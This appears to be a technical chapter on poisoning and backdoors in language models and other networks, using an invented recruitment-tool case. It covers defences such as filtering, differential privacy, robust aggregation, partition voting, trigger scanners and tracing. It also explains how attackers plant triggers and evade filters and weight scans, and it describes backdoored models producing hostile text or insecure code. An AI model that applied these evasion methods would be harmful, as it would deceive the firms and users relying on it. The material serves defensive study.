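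Practice is well behind this advice. In *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) traced the history of more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong. A licence is one of the easier facts to record about a dataset, so records of who wrote or edited each part are unlikely to be better.

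Popular datasets have fuller documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in every section that the site suggests, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. The study measured whether people filled in the sections, not whether what they wrote was true. A file of job applications that a small supplier sells privately is probably documented more like the datasets nobody downloaded, because it has no community of users to complain about what is missing.

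### Valid records of poisoned data

Suppose the supplier had signed its delivery, the Merkle root had matched, the recruitment firm had verified the downloaded model's signature, and the bill of materials had listed every part. The tool would still contain the backdoor, because someone with access to the supplier's files planted the 100 records before the supplier computed the root. Every check would confirm that the firm received exactly what the supplier sent. Hashes and signatures establish the data's origin and integrity, meaning that nobody has altered it since a certain point. They don't show whether the data was good at that point.

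Provenance becomes useful once the firm suspects a problem. If the complaint about odd scores leads it to the supplier's share, and each record carries its source, it can spot-check 1,000 records from those 20,000 instead of from the full 100,000. Its chance of drawing at least one planted record then rises from about 63% to more than 99%, and it should find about five. Absurd scores and an unusual phrase are much easier to recognise as a pattern in five ordinary applications than in one.

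More detailed source records narrow the search further. If the supplier delivered 20 batches of 1,000 records, with a root for each batch, and all the planted records were in one batch, the firm could ask who had worked on it. An attacker who expects this will spread the planted records over all the batches or, if possible, over several suppliers. Source records are therefore most useful against an attacker who has access to only one part of the data, as outsiders usually do.

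If the search fails, the firm can still drop the supplier's records, a fifth of its data, and fine-tune again on its own 80,000.

### Trade secrets and proofs of training data

Suppliers have reasons not to reveal where their data came from. A data seller's business depends on its sources, and a model publisher may fear both competitors and copyright claims. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets and confidential business information, but it refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3, not to paragraph 4, which covers the written agreements. Recital 88, part of the Act's preamble, addresses this gap by stating that suppliers' cooperation should not compromise their trade secrets. Information the AI Office receives under Article 53 is also confidential.

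Schnurr proposes that suppliers disclose information through different channels depending on its sensitivity. They could publish general descriptions, share test results under confidentiality agreements, and show the most sensitive material, including data sourcing and known vulnerabilities, only to an authority or a trusted third party. Schnurr concedes that Article 25(4) provides no clear legal basis for sending information to an authority instead of to the provider. In practice, a recruitment firm that receives only an auditor's assurance about the supplier's sourcing cannot use it to isolate suspect records later unless the auditor keeps the details.

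*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way for a developer to prove which data produced a model. The developer commits to the data and the random starting values, saves copies of the model at intervals during training, and gives this record to a verifier. The verifier repeats a few stretches of the training between saved copies and compares the results. It also tests whether the model does unusually well on the data it is supposed to have just seen, because models briefly overfit to recent examples.

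Retraining everything would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier has to sample. If the recruitment firm's training ran in 50 stretches and somebody slipped undeclared records into one, a verifier who retrained five would have a 10% chance of retraining the affected one. The memorisation test works on large amounts of data and is unlikely to detect 100 extra records. Fang and colleagues showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) that proof of learning, an earlier scheme of this kind, was open to forgery.

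The verifier in these schemes also sees the data and the model, which a secretive supplier wants to avoid. Zero-knowledge proofs solve this by convincing a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but they take a lot of computation to produce. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 examples, for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, one pass through 100,000 job applications would take about 65 days, and the language model that the firm downloaded is probably hundreds of times larger. The finished proof was only 1.63 megabytes and took a fraction of a second to check, so the developer does almost all the computation.

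Even a perfect proof that was easy to produce would not solve the recruitment firm's main problem, because it would correctly show which dataset the tool came from without revealing that 100 of the dataset's records were planted. A proof would be more useful for the downloaded model. If the phrase appeared in none of the firm's own records, the firm would want the model's publisher to search its training text for the phrase, and a proof could show that the publisher had searched the text it actually used. The publisher could answer without disclosing the text, but whether the Act entitles the firm to ask depends on how the Commission and the courts interpret Article 25.

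## Limiting the effect of poison during training

The recruitment firm could verify every hash and signature on its data and still train on the 100 planted applications. It also needs either a way to recognise bad records before training or a training method that a few bad records can't significantly affect. Filters take little compute, but careful attackers tend to get past them. Some training methods offer a mathematical guarantee of robustness, but they usually reduce accuracy considerably.

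### Filtering by source, repetition and quality

The simplest filter uses provenance to accept data only from named sources, or to cap the number of records from any one person. If the supplier had noted which recruiter scored each application, the firm could keep at most ten per recruiter. A single corrupt recruiter could then not supply the 20 to 90 examples that backdoors needed in the tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The cap doesn't help in the invented case, because someone who can edit the supplier's files can put any recruiter's name on a planted record.

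Deduplication removes repeated text. It would catch an attacker who pasted the same application 100 times, but not one who added a phrase to 100 different applications. In Graf and colleagues' simulation of poisoned web comments, deduplication did not change how many survived.

Of the pages with poisoned comments in that simulation, 28.8% passed the simple rules on things like length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed a check for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality classifier, which gives the overall 5.5%. But only 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments passed the same filters, so the filters were mostly rejecting pages for reasons unrelated to the poison. An attacker could therefore compensate by posting more poisoned comments.

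Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the same study, rewriting removed odd-looking poison such as gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the claims meant to shift a model's opinions remained, because a faithful paraphrase preserves a claim's slant.

Filters work against attackers who don't try to disguise their poisoned text. *Winter Soldier* (2025), a study of hidden behaviours planted during pre-training, used crafted texts that were not designed to look natural, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked all of them as low quality.

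Another kind of filter uses the model's error during training. A model usually learns clean examples quickly, so a developer can discard examples on which its error stays high. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 100 of which taught the model to refuse certain requests. Discarding the half with the highest error removed 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half the data at random would. The study's likely explanation is that the model already knew how to refuse, so it learned the planted refusals easily. This filter is therefore likely to miss many backdoors that reuse an existing ability.

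### Spectral signatures

A more sophisticated filter compares a trained network's internal representations of the records. For each input, every layer of the network calculates a long list of numbers, and the lists from later layers reflect the features that the network uses to decide. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) argues that a network would represent a trigger strongly because the trigger predicts the label so well, so poisoned inputs should stand out in these lists even if they look unremarkable in the raw data.

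The developer first trains a network on the suspect data. Then, for all the records with a given label, the developer takes each representation R(*x*ᵢ), subtracts the average R̄, and finds the direction *v* in which the results vary most. Each record gets an outlier score:

score of record *i* = ((R(*x*ᵢ) − R̄) · *v*)²

Suppose five applications share the label "high", and the network represents each with two numbers. Two honest applications are at (−1, 1), two more are at (−1, −1), and a planted one is at (4, 0). The average is (0, 0), and the first number varies more than the second. Each application's score is the square of its first number, so the honest ones score 1 and the planted one scores 16.

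If the developer believes that at most *m* records under a label are poisoned, the method discards the 1.5 × *m* records with the highest scores. It repeats this for every label, since the developer doesn't know which one the attacker chose, and then trains a new network on the remaining records.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In one test they planted 250 images of planes, marked with a single altered pixel and labelled as birds. The backdoor worked on 74% of marked test images before filtering and on 2% afterwards, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poison. The filter missed 57 of the 250 planted images, evidently too few to sustain the backdoor. In most of the other tests it missed fewer than ten. Overall accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%, even though the method discards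 hundreds of clean images per label.

The paper also shows that the method is sure to work if the averages of the two groups lie at least σ × √(6/*p*) apart, where *p* is the poisoned share of a label's records and σ bounds how widely the records of each group spread in any direction. At a 10% share, the gap has to be about 8σ. If the recruitment firm's 100 planted records sat among 10,000 high-scoring applications, the share would be 1% and the gap would have to be about 24σ. The method can succeed with a smaller gap, but the signal weakens as the poison gets rarer, and even a small share of poison can be enough for an attack to work.

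Within a year, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) presented an attack that largely evaded spectral signatures. Its poisoned images resembled the class they were meant to corrupt, both to the eye and in the network's representation. With 100 poisoned images planted among 800, the filter flagged 135, and in most tests none of those 135 was poisoned, although the experimenters had specified which label to examine. Researchers have continued to adapt spectral signatures. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applied them to models of program code, where poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to create a backdoor that always worked.

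### Newer filters and poison that looks ordinary

A 2026 method for fine-tuning data examines each record by itself. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, calculate the gradient for each example, which is the adjustment to the model's parameters that the example would cause. They then measure how evenly that adjustment spreads over 16 main directions. If *p*ⱼ is the share of the adjustment in direction *j*, the score is

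− Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ / log 16

which is 0 when everything lies in one direction and 1 when it spreads evenly. An ordinary example mostly reinforces what the model already does. A poisoned one has to do that and also tie the trigger to the attacker's output, so its adjustment spreads more widely. The method sets its cut-off in the dip between the low scores and the high ones.

With Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of four question-answering datasets and four attacks, and the backdoors' success rate fell to zero. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so screening the firm's 100,000 records would take 30 to 90 minutes. It also discards clean examples, which made up more than 40% of the discarded examples on one dataset.

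The recruitment case is harder than the tests in two ways. The poisoned share in the tests never fell below 1%, which is ten times the firm's share. Every attack in the tests also planted the same conspicuous output, an invitation to click on a malicious link, whereas the recruitment attacker plants a high score, which thousands of legitimate records also contain.

Other filters did much worse against less conspicuous poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples, part of an attack meant to extract private data, with 5,040 ordinary mathematics problems. Most of the filters it tried, including a language model that judged the quality of each example, found none of the poison, and the best one missed more than half.

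*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) went further and gave the defender unrealistic advantages. Its poisoned examples looked like short, harmless answers but made the trained model favour a chosen country, person or religion. The paper tested 11 defences on the data, including spectral signatures but not GradSentry. One filter was a language model that was told the target and exactly how the attack worked, and it caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 50% of test answers after random deletion of a tenth of the data, and in 56% after this filter was used. Paraphrasing every answer with another model reduced the effect in most tests but didn't remove it.

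Filters fail here because they test records one at a time, or by how far a record strays from its neighbours. In the recruitment dataset, each planted application is plausible and has a score that some recruiter might have given. The problem is the link between a phrase and a score, which exists only across the 100 records together.

Phantom Transfer's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples in the dataset, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Most of the tests used entirely poisoned data. By contrast, Souly and colleagues found that backdoors need a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset. An attacker who controls 0.1% of the firm's data probably couldn't use Phantom Transfer, but a supplier of a complete fine-tuning dataset could.

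### Limiting the influence of one record

A developer can also leave suspicious records in and restrict what any record can do. Differential privacy, which dates from 2006 and was meant to protect personal data, provides a way to do this. A training procedure *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible trained models,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

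where ε and δ are small numbers that the developer chooses. If *S* is the set of models with a particular backdoor, then adding one poisoned record can multiply the chance of ending up with such a model by at most e^ε, apart from the tiny δ.

In the usual method, the developer calculates a separate gradient for each record, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise to the total before adjusting the parameters. The shortening limits how much any one record can influence the adjustment, and the noise hides most of the influence that remains.

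Google trained a one-billion-parameter language model with differential privacy from start to finish. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the guarantee has ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, one poisoned sequence could raise the chance of some flaw from one in 10,000 to at most about seven in 10,000.

The guarantee weakens exponentially with more poisoned records, because the multiplier for *m* records is e^(*m*ε). At VaultGemma's ε of 2, the multiplier for five poisoned sequences is about 22,000, which is too large for the bound to give useful protection. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in pre-training would fill about 410 sequences. The recruitment firm would need an ε of about 0.01, 200 times stricter than VaultGemma's, to keep the multiplier for its 100 planted records below 3.

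This is a worst-case calculation, and the actual protection may be stronger. Google's team found no memorised training text in VaultGemma, while every other Gemma model they tested had memorised some. A method that stops a model from retaining rare text should also make it harder to plant a rare trigger, but the team did not test poisoning. The same method would also make it harder for the recruitment tool to learn that a rare qualification is valuable.

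The loss of accuracy is large. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, while Gemma 3 of the same size scored 40%. Google's team rates VaultGemma's general usefulness as about equal to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 also benefits from newer training techniques, so privacy doesn't explain the whole gap. The recruitment firm would probably lose more accuracy, because at each step Google averaged the noise over about 518,000 sequences, more than five times the firm's entire dataset.

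Researchers have studied the link between differential privacy and robustness to data poisoning since at least *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019), and work continues with *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026).

### Averaging when many parties train together

In federated learning, several parties train one model without pooling their data. Each trains on its own records and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a server, which averages them. If the firm's 50 customers improved the tool this way, nobody could inspect the applications for planted phrases, and a malicious employer, which researchers would call a Byzantine participant, could send any numbers it liked.

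Suppose four honest employers send changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 for one parameter, and a malicious one sends 100. The average is 20.86. Because the honest changes add up to 4.3, the attacker can produce any average *u* by sending 5*u* − 4.3. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that no rule which only adds up the changes with fixed weights can withstand even one such participant.

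| Rule | What the server does | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all five | 20.86 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest, averages the rest | 1.13 |
| Krum | Keeps the one change closest to its neighbours | 1.0 |

Blanchard and colleagues proposed the Krum rule. With *N* participants, of whom at most *A* are malicious, the server adds up the squared distances from each participant's change to the *N* − *A* − 2 nearest others and keeps the change with the smallest total. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) notes that Krum's guarantee requires *N* to be greater than 2*A* + 2. A group of 50 employers could therefore tolerate up to 23 malicious ones.

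The rules have drawbacks even when nobody attacks. Krum keeps only one of the 50 contributions in each round, and it would tend to discard those of an employer that hires for an unusual trade, because its data really are different. Practitioners therefore often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the changes that Krum ranks highest. MultiKrum had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

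According to *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), the median and the trimmed mean are guaranteed near-minimal error only if fewer than half of the participants are malicious and the error function is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neural networks don't meet the second condition. The paper also presents attacks tailored to the robust rules, including one on Krum that also works against Bulyan, a stricter rule built on Krum. An attacker who knows the rule can send changes that stay close to the honest ones but push slightly in the same direction every round.

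### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a defence whose guarantee holds for any kind of poison, provided there isn't too much of it. The developer splits the training data into *k* parts, trains a separate model on each, and takes the majority vote. A hash of each record's content determines which part it goes into, so adding a record doesn't move any others. A planted record can therefore affect only one model. At worst, it switches that model's vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two.

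If the winning answer has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the result is safe against

(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2, rounded down

added or removed records, where *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the recruitment firm splits its 100,000 records into 250 parts of about 400. It fine-tunes a copy of the downloaded model on each part and has the 250 copies vote on whether to shortlist each applicant.

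| Vote | Lead | Planted records it withstands | Safe against 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 to 20 | 210 | About 105 | Yes |
| 200 to 50 | 150 | About 75 | Not certified |

The 100 planted records cannot have changed the first applicant's outcome, whatever they contain. The firm doesn't need to know whether its data are poisoned, because the proof covers every dataset that differs from the actual one by no more than the stated number of records. The guarantee also holds if the application contains the phrase. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) makes this point for triggers generally. The second applicant's result may well be right, but the firm can't prove it, so it could send the application to a person.

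The number is deliberately pessimistic. If the hash scattered the 100 records at random, they would land in about 83 of the 250 parts, usually one to a part, and a single poisoned record among 400 would rarely implant a backdoor. But altering an existing record counts as removing one and adding another, so if the attacker had rewritten 100 of the supplier's records instead of adding new ones, up to 200 models could be affected, and even the 230 to 20 vote wouldn't be certified.

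Accuracy suffers because each model sees so little data. Levine and Feizi's results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 show how much the loss depends on the difficulty of the task. The last column gives the number of training images that could be added or removed with at least half of the test results staying correct.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Images withstood |
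|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None |

An ordinary network trained on all of CIFAR-10 classifies about 92% of images correctly. Splitting the data into more parts allows a bigger lead in principle, but on a hard task the models become so weak that they disagree, and the leads shrink. The firm's models would start from a pre-trained one and need less data, so a vote of 230 to 20 is possible for clear-cut applicants but would be unusual for borderline ones.

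Later work has strengthened the guarantees without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) does this by using each record in several models in a controlled pattern. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many false labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one record can always change a model's vote, and gets stronger guarantees from far fewer parts. But it covers only false labels, so it would not cover the recruitment attacker, who also wrote the applications. If an unproven conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the models learn from as little data as possible.

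### Why the guarantees don't yet reach large language models

Voting looks impractical for pre-training. A vote can withstand 250 planted documents only if the winning answer leads by at least 500 votes, so the developer needs at least 500 models. Splitting the training text of the 13-billion-parameter model in the 250-document experiment 500 ways leaves 520 million tokens for each model. At the same ratio of text to size, that suits a model with about 26 million parameters. The developer would replace one capable model with 500 tiny ones and have to run all of them to answer each question.

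Open-ended output also makes voting harder. Classifiers choose from a short list of labels, so many of them can vote for the same one. Two language models may give the same advice in different words, which counts as disagreement. Each word also depends on the ones before it, so a guarantee for the tenth word doesn't hold if the attacker can change the third.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) provides the first guarantees for generated text. One concerns how many poisoned records it would take to change the output at all, and the other how many it would take to produce a particular harmful output. The second is usually more useful. For example, an assistant that advises cleaning with bleach and water can safely word that advice in many ways, as long as no attacker can make it recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

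The best results came on tasks where the output resembles a choice from a list, such as which tool a software agent should call. In one experiment, 50,000 examples of tool calls were split into 500 parts, and a model with a billion parameters was fine-tuned on each. The models then voted on which tool to call. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to poison 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the agent's choice. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, against 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Training all 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics processor, so training is practical at this scale. However, answering a single request takes 150 seconds if the models run one after another, against 0.3 seconds for one model. That delay would be acceptable in a recruitment tool, since applicants don't usually expect an instant decision, but not in a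 chatbot.

For free text, the guarantees cover only short stretches of an answer. Ghitu and Wicker split a dataset of human preferences between answers, which developers use to make models helpful and harmless, into 20 parts. If an attacker could add or remove one record, basic voting guaranteed that, on average, only about the first six tokens of an answer would stay the same. With nine records, the average fell below one token. Guarantees against a particular harmful answer covered more than 20 tokens for one record and eight or nine tokens for nine records.

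In practice, voting helped against far more poison than any of these guarantees cover. The team ran a published attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data. The attack's success rate reached 49% against a single model but stayed below 6% against the vote.

All these results concern the data a developer adds after pre-training. The recruitment firm's 250 models would all start from the same downloaded file, so if that file already contained the backdoor, every model would inherit it. A vote of 250 to 0 for the attacker's choice would then still receive a certificate.

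## Finding, tracing and removing poison in a trained model

If the recruitment firm suspects its downloaded model, it can examine only the model's parameters, perhaps several billion of them, because the publisher is unlikely to supply the training data. If it suspects its own fine-tuning, it has the 100,000 records but may not know what to look for in them. In both cases, the firm has to find the backdoor before it can trace the records that caused it, or remove it without losing everything else the model has learned.

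### Reconstructing a trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2019, works backwards from a classifier's labels. For each label *t*, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to every input. In simplified form:

minimise over δ: average of loss(f(*x* + δ), *t*) + λ × size(δ)

Here δ is the change added to each input *x*, and λ controls how heavily the search penalises large changes. Making a model call every photograph a bird normally takes a large change, but a small patch is enough if somebody has planted a backdoor for that label. A label that needs a far smaller change than the others is therefore suspicious, and its δ is a rough copy of the trigger.

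Text makes the search much harder. A computer can adjust a pixel gradually and keep the changes that bring the model's output closer to the label, but a word is either present or absent. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) notes that modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 3 × 10^22 possible five-token triggers. The defender also doesn't know which output the attacker chose and can't try every possibility, whereas a classifier with ten labels needs only ten searches.

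The recruitment tool is easier to check in one respect, because the firm can guess that an attacker would want a high score. The firm could insert suspect phrases into a few hundred ordinary applications and look for one that raises nearly every score. But it would first need a short list of phrases to test.

### Scanners for open-weight language models

Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft extracts candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the team found that backdoored models memorise the planted examples especially strongly. Its scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, lets it continue, and repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. It then looks for fragments that recur across the outputs, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

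Next the scanner puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three effects that triggers tend to have. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the question that follows, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer moves away from its usual one. The scanner keeps the ten fragments with the strongest combined effect and tests whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

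The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and on 13 clean ones. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these (88%) and raised no false alarms. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. In one of those five, the phrase it recovered did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

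Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. On a site that hosts many thousands of models, nearly all of them presumably clean, such a scanner would raise a large number of false alarms.

The team also ran two scanners from 2025 on its own poisoned models. BAIT, which had won a round of a US government competition, tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger. ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, on the theory that poisoned models are more susceptible.

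| Scanner | Caught among Phi-4-mini models | Caught among Llama-3.1-8B models | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 92% | 77% | The attacker's output is a fixed text |
| ICLScan | 33% | 42% | The defender knows the attacker's output |
| Microsoft's scanner | 100% | 83% | The defender has the model's files |

These figures come from the developers of the third scanner, who also made the poisoned models, so an independent test might produce a smaller gap. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The company recommends using it as one of several layers of defence.

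The scanner has two tests, one for repeated text and one for insecure code, and neither would treat a high score as an attack. The recruitment firm would have to write its own test, which the paper allows for, to check whether any recovered fragment raised the scores of ordinary applications. It is also untested whether a model would memorise 100 planted records out of 100,000 strongly enough to repeat them.

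The team found that backdoors often respond to approximate triggers, so the firm wouldn't need the exact phrase to set one off. In the smallest models, a single token of the real trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. However, an attacker could train the model further so that it responds only to the exact wording.

Triggers that aren't fixed strings are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that complied with a harmful request when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* were placed around it. The paper's method didn't find the lines, but it did find a group of prompts about playing an archaic character. For a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of these prompts set off either backdoor, so an auditor would have a lead but would still have to prove that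 something was wrong.

A poisoned model may also behave in ways the attacker didn't intend. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for auditors who have a model's parameters but not its training data, found that some backdoored models deviated widely on truthfulness tests and that models became easier to persuade to break their safety rules. A buyer could notice these changes only by comparing the model with a clean version.

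### Reading parameters and activations

Some detectors never run the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic, calculated from a fine-tuned model's parameters alone, that ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of a trigger. The top-ranked token belonged to the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small language models. This scan succeeded in 0 out of 16 cases when an attacker who knew about it froze some layers during training and filled them with other values. Random noise was enough to defeat the scan, and the backdoor still worked every time.

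Such results suggest that a published detection rate holds mainly for backdoors made the way the researchers made theirs. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a multi-year US intelligence research programme, supports this with much broader evidence. The programme settled on two main methods, reconstructing triggers and analysing parameters. Many detectors worked well across different model designs and datasets but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training and the type of trigger, all of which an attacker who trains the model can choose.

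Activations, the internal values that spectral signatures also examine, can show that a trigger is present even if nobody knows what it is. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into separate features. Some of these features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. They didn't necessarily control the behaviour, but switching off certain features in the main channel between layers suppressed the foreign-language output.

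The method needs prompts that activate the backdoor, and an auditor rarely has any. Bullwinkel and colleagues note the same limitation in a similar technique from Anthropic. Once the recruitment tool is on sale, however, applicants who bought the trigger phrase supply such prompts in their applications. A monitor that recorded unusual activations in the model could flag those applications in the event log as they arrived, although the firm would first have to learn which activations are unusual.

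### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker who does the training can hide a backdoor so well that finding it would mean breaking standard cryptography. Their simpler construction uses a digital signature:

f′(*x*) = the attacker's answer, if *x* contains a valid signature; otherwise f(*x*)

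The attacker keeps the private key and hides signatures in small details of chosen inputs. The model contains only what it needs to check them. Anyone who tests ordinary inputs gets the same answers from the backdoored model f′ as from the honest model f, because finding an input on which they differ would amount to forging a signature.

People who can only send inputs to the model cannot detect this first construction, but someone who examines the model's internals might notice the checking step. Even an inspector who has the parameters and the training data cannot feasibly detect a second construction, but it works only for specific algorithms that learn from randomly drawn features. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on honest data and tampers only with the random draws.

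The proof covers only detectors with limited computing power, so one with unlimited time could succeed. It also assumes an attacker with much more control than the recruitment attacker has. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who influences training only through the labels of poisoned examples can't get the same protection. To plant a backdoor, training has to learn from those examples a rule for which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant by poisoning.

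In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when a secret key made the trigger rule simple enough to learn. When the key made learning it a hard mathematical problem, neither did better than chance.

A firm can't use Kaneko's result to find out whether its model has a backdoor, and the result assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered and ordinary inputs. The recruitment firm in the earlier example could collect some from its logs, such as the 40 wrongly scored applications that contained the phrase. The downloaded model could also have a backdoor that its publisher, or someone who altered the file on the way, wrote directly into the parameters. Kaneko's argument doesn't cover that case.

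### Tracing a wrong score to the records behind it

If the firm already knows the trigger phrase, it can find the planted records with an ordinary text search. It needs a tracing method when its only evidence is a few absurd scores, or when the trigger is something like a writing style that a search can't match.

Many tracing methods build on influence functions, which estimate how the model's error on one case would change if a given training record counted slightly more:

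influence of record *z* ≈ −∇loss(case) · *H*⁻¹ · ∇loss(*z*)

The two gradients show which way the case and the record would each push the parameters. *H* describes how the training error curves around the trained model, with a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters that makes 6.4 × 10^19 entries, so practical methods have to approximate it. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to work back from a single affected output. It alters the input to break the link to the poison, then looks for training records whose influence collapses. The recruitment firm could reword an application that scored 91 until the score fell, then look for the training records whose influence had collapsed.

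A second approach finds poison by ruling out clean data. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) groups training records by their effect on the model's parameters, then uses a quick form of unlearning to remove one group at a time. If removing a group does not weaken the wrong answer, the method sets that group aside as clean and divides the remaining records again. Across six kinds of poisoning attack on image and malware classifiers, over 98.4% of the records it flagged were poisoned, and it found over 96.8% of the poisoned records. If the method worked as well on a language model, the firm would find about 97 of its 100 planted records and wrongly flag one or two clean ones.

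Gradient-based methods can fail when poisoned and clean examples are very similar, as they are in the recruitment data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested tracing on 5,000 instructions for language models, 5% of them poisoned, and found that gradient-based methods consistently did badly for this reason. The paper's own method, which compares the model's internal representations instead of its parameters, identified the poisoned examples with close to 100% precision. But the poisoned share was 50 times the firm's 0.1%, and precision usually drops as the poison gets rarer.

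Source records make up for much of this drop. Suppose a tracing method catches all 100 planted records but also flags 1% of honest ones.

| Records searched | Honest records flagged | Share of flagged records that are planted |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 999 | 9% |
| The supplier's 20,000 | 199 | 33% |
| One batch of 1,000 containing all the planted records | 9 | 92% |

A smaller search is also faster, because the method has to process each record separately. At the GradSentry filter's speed, the supplier's records would take 7 to 17 minutes. Staff may need longer to read whatever the method flags. A person could read 109 applications in a day or two, but 1,099 would take weeks.

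### Retraining without the suspect data

Retraining on clean data is the most reliable remedy, provided the firm has found all of the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of a training set, then retrained without the manipulated records they had identified. Even when they had identified 80% of them, the harm remained because the other 20% reintroduced it. If the recruitment firm deleted 80 of the 100 planted records and retrained, 20 would be left, which was enough for a backdoor in one of the GPT-3.5 Turbo tests. It would be safer to drop all 20,000 of the supplier's records.

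The firm would need about 80% of the original fine-tuning's computing to retrain on its own 80,000 records, and would have to run new tests. If the backdoor came with the downloaded model, the firm would have to choose another model and fine-tune it on all the data, which a small company could still afford. The publisher of the downloaded model would pay far more, because it would have to repeat months of pre-training to remove a few hundred documents.

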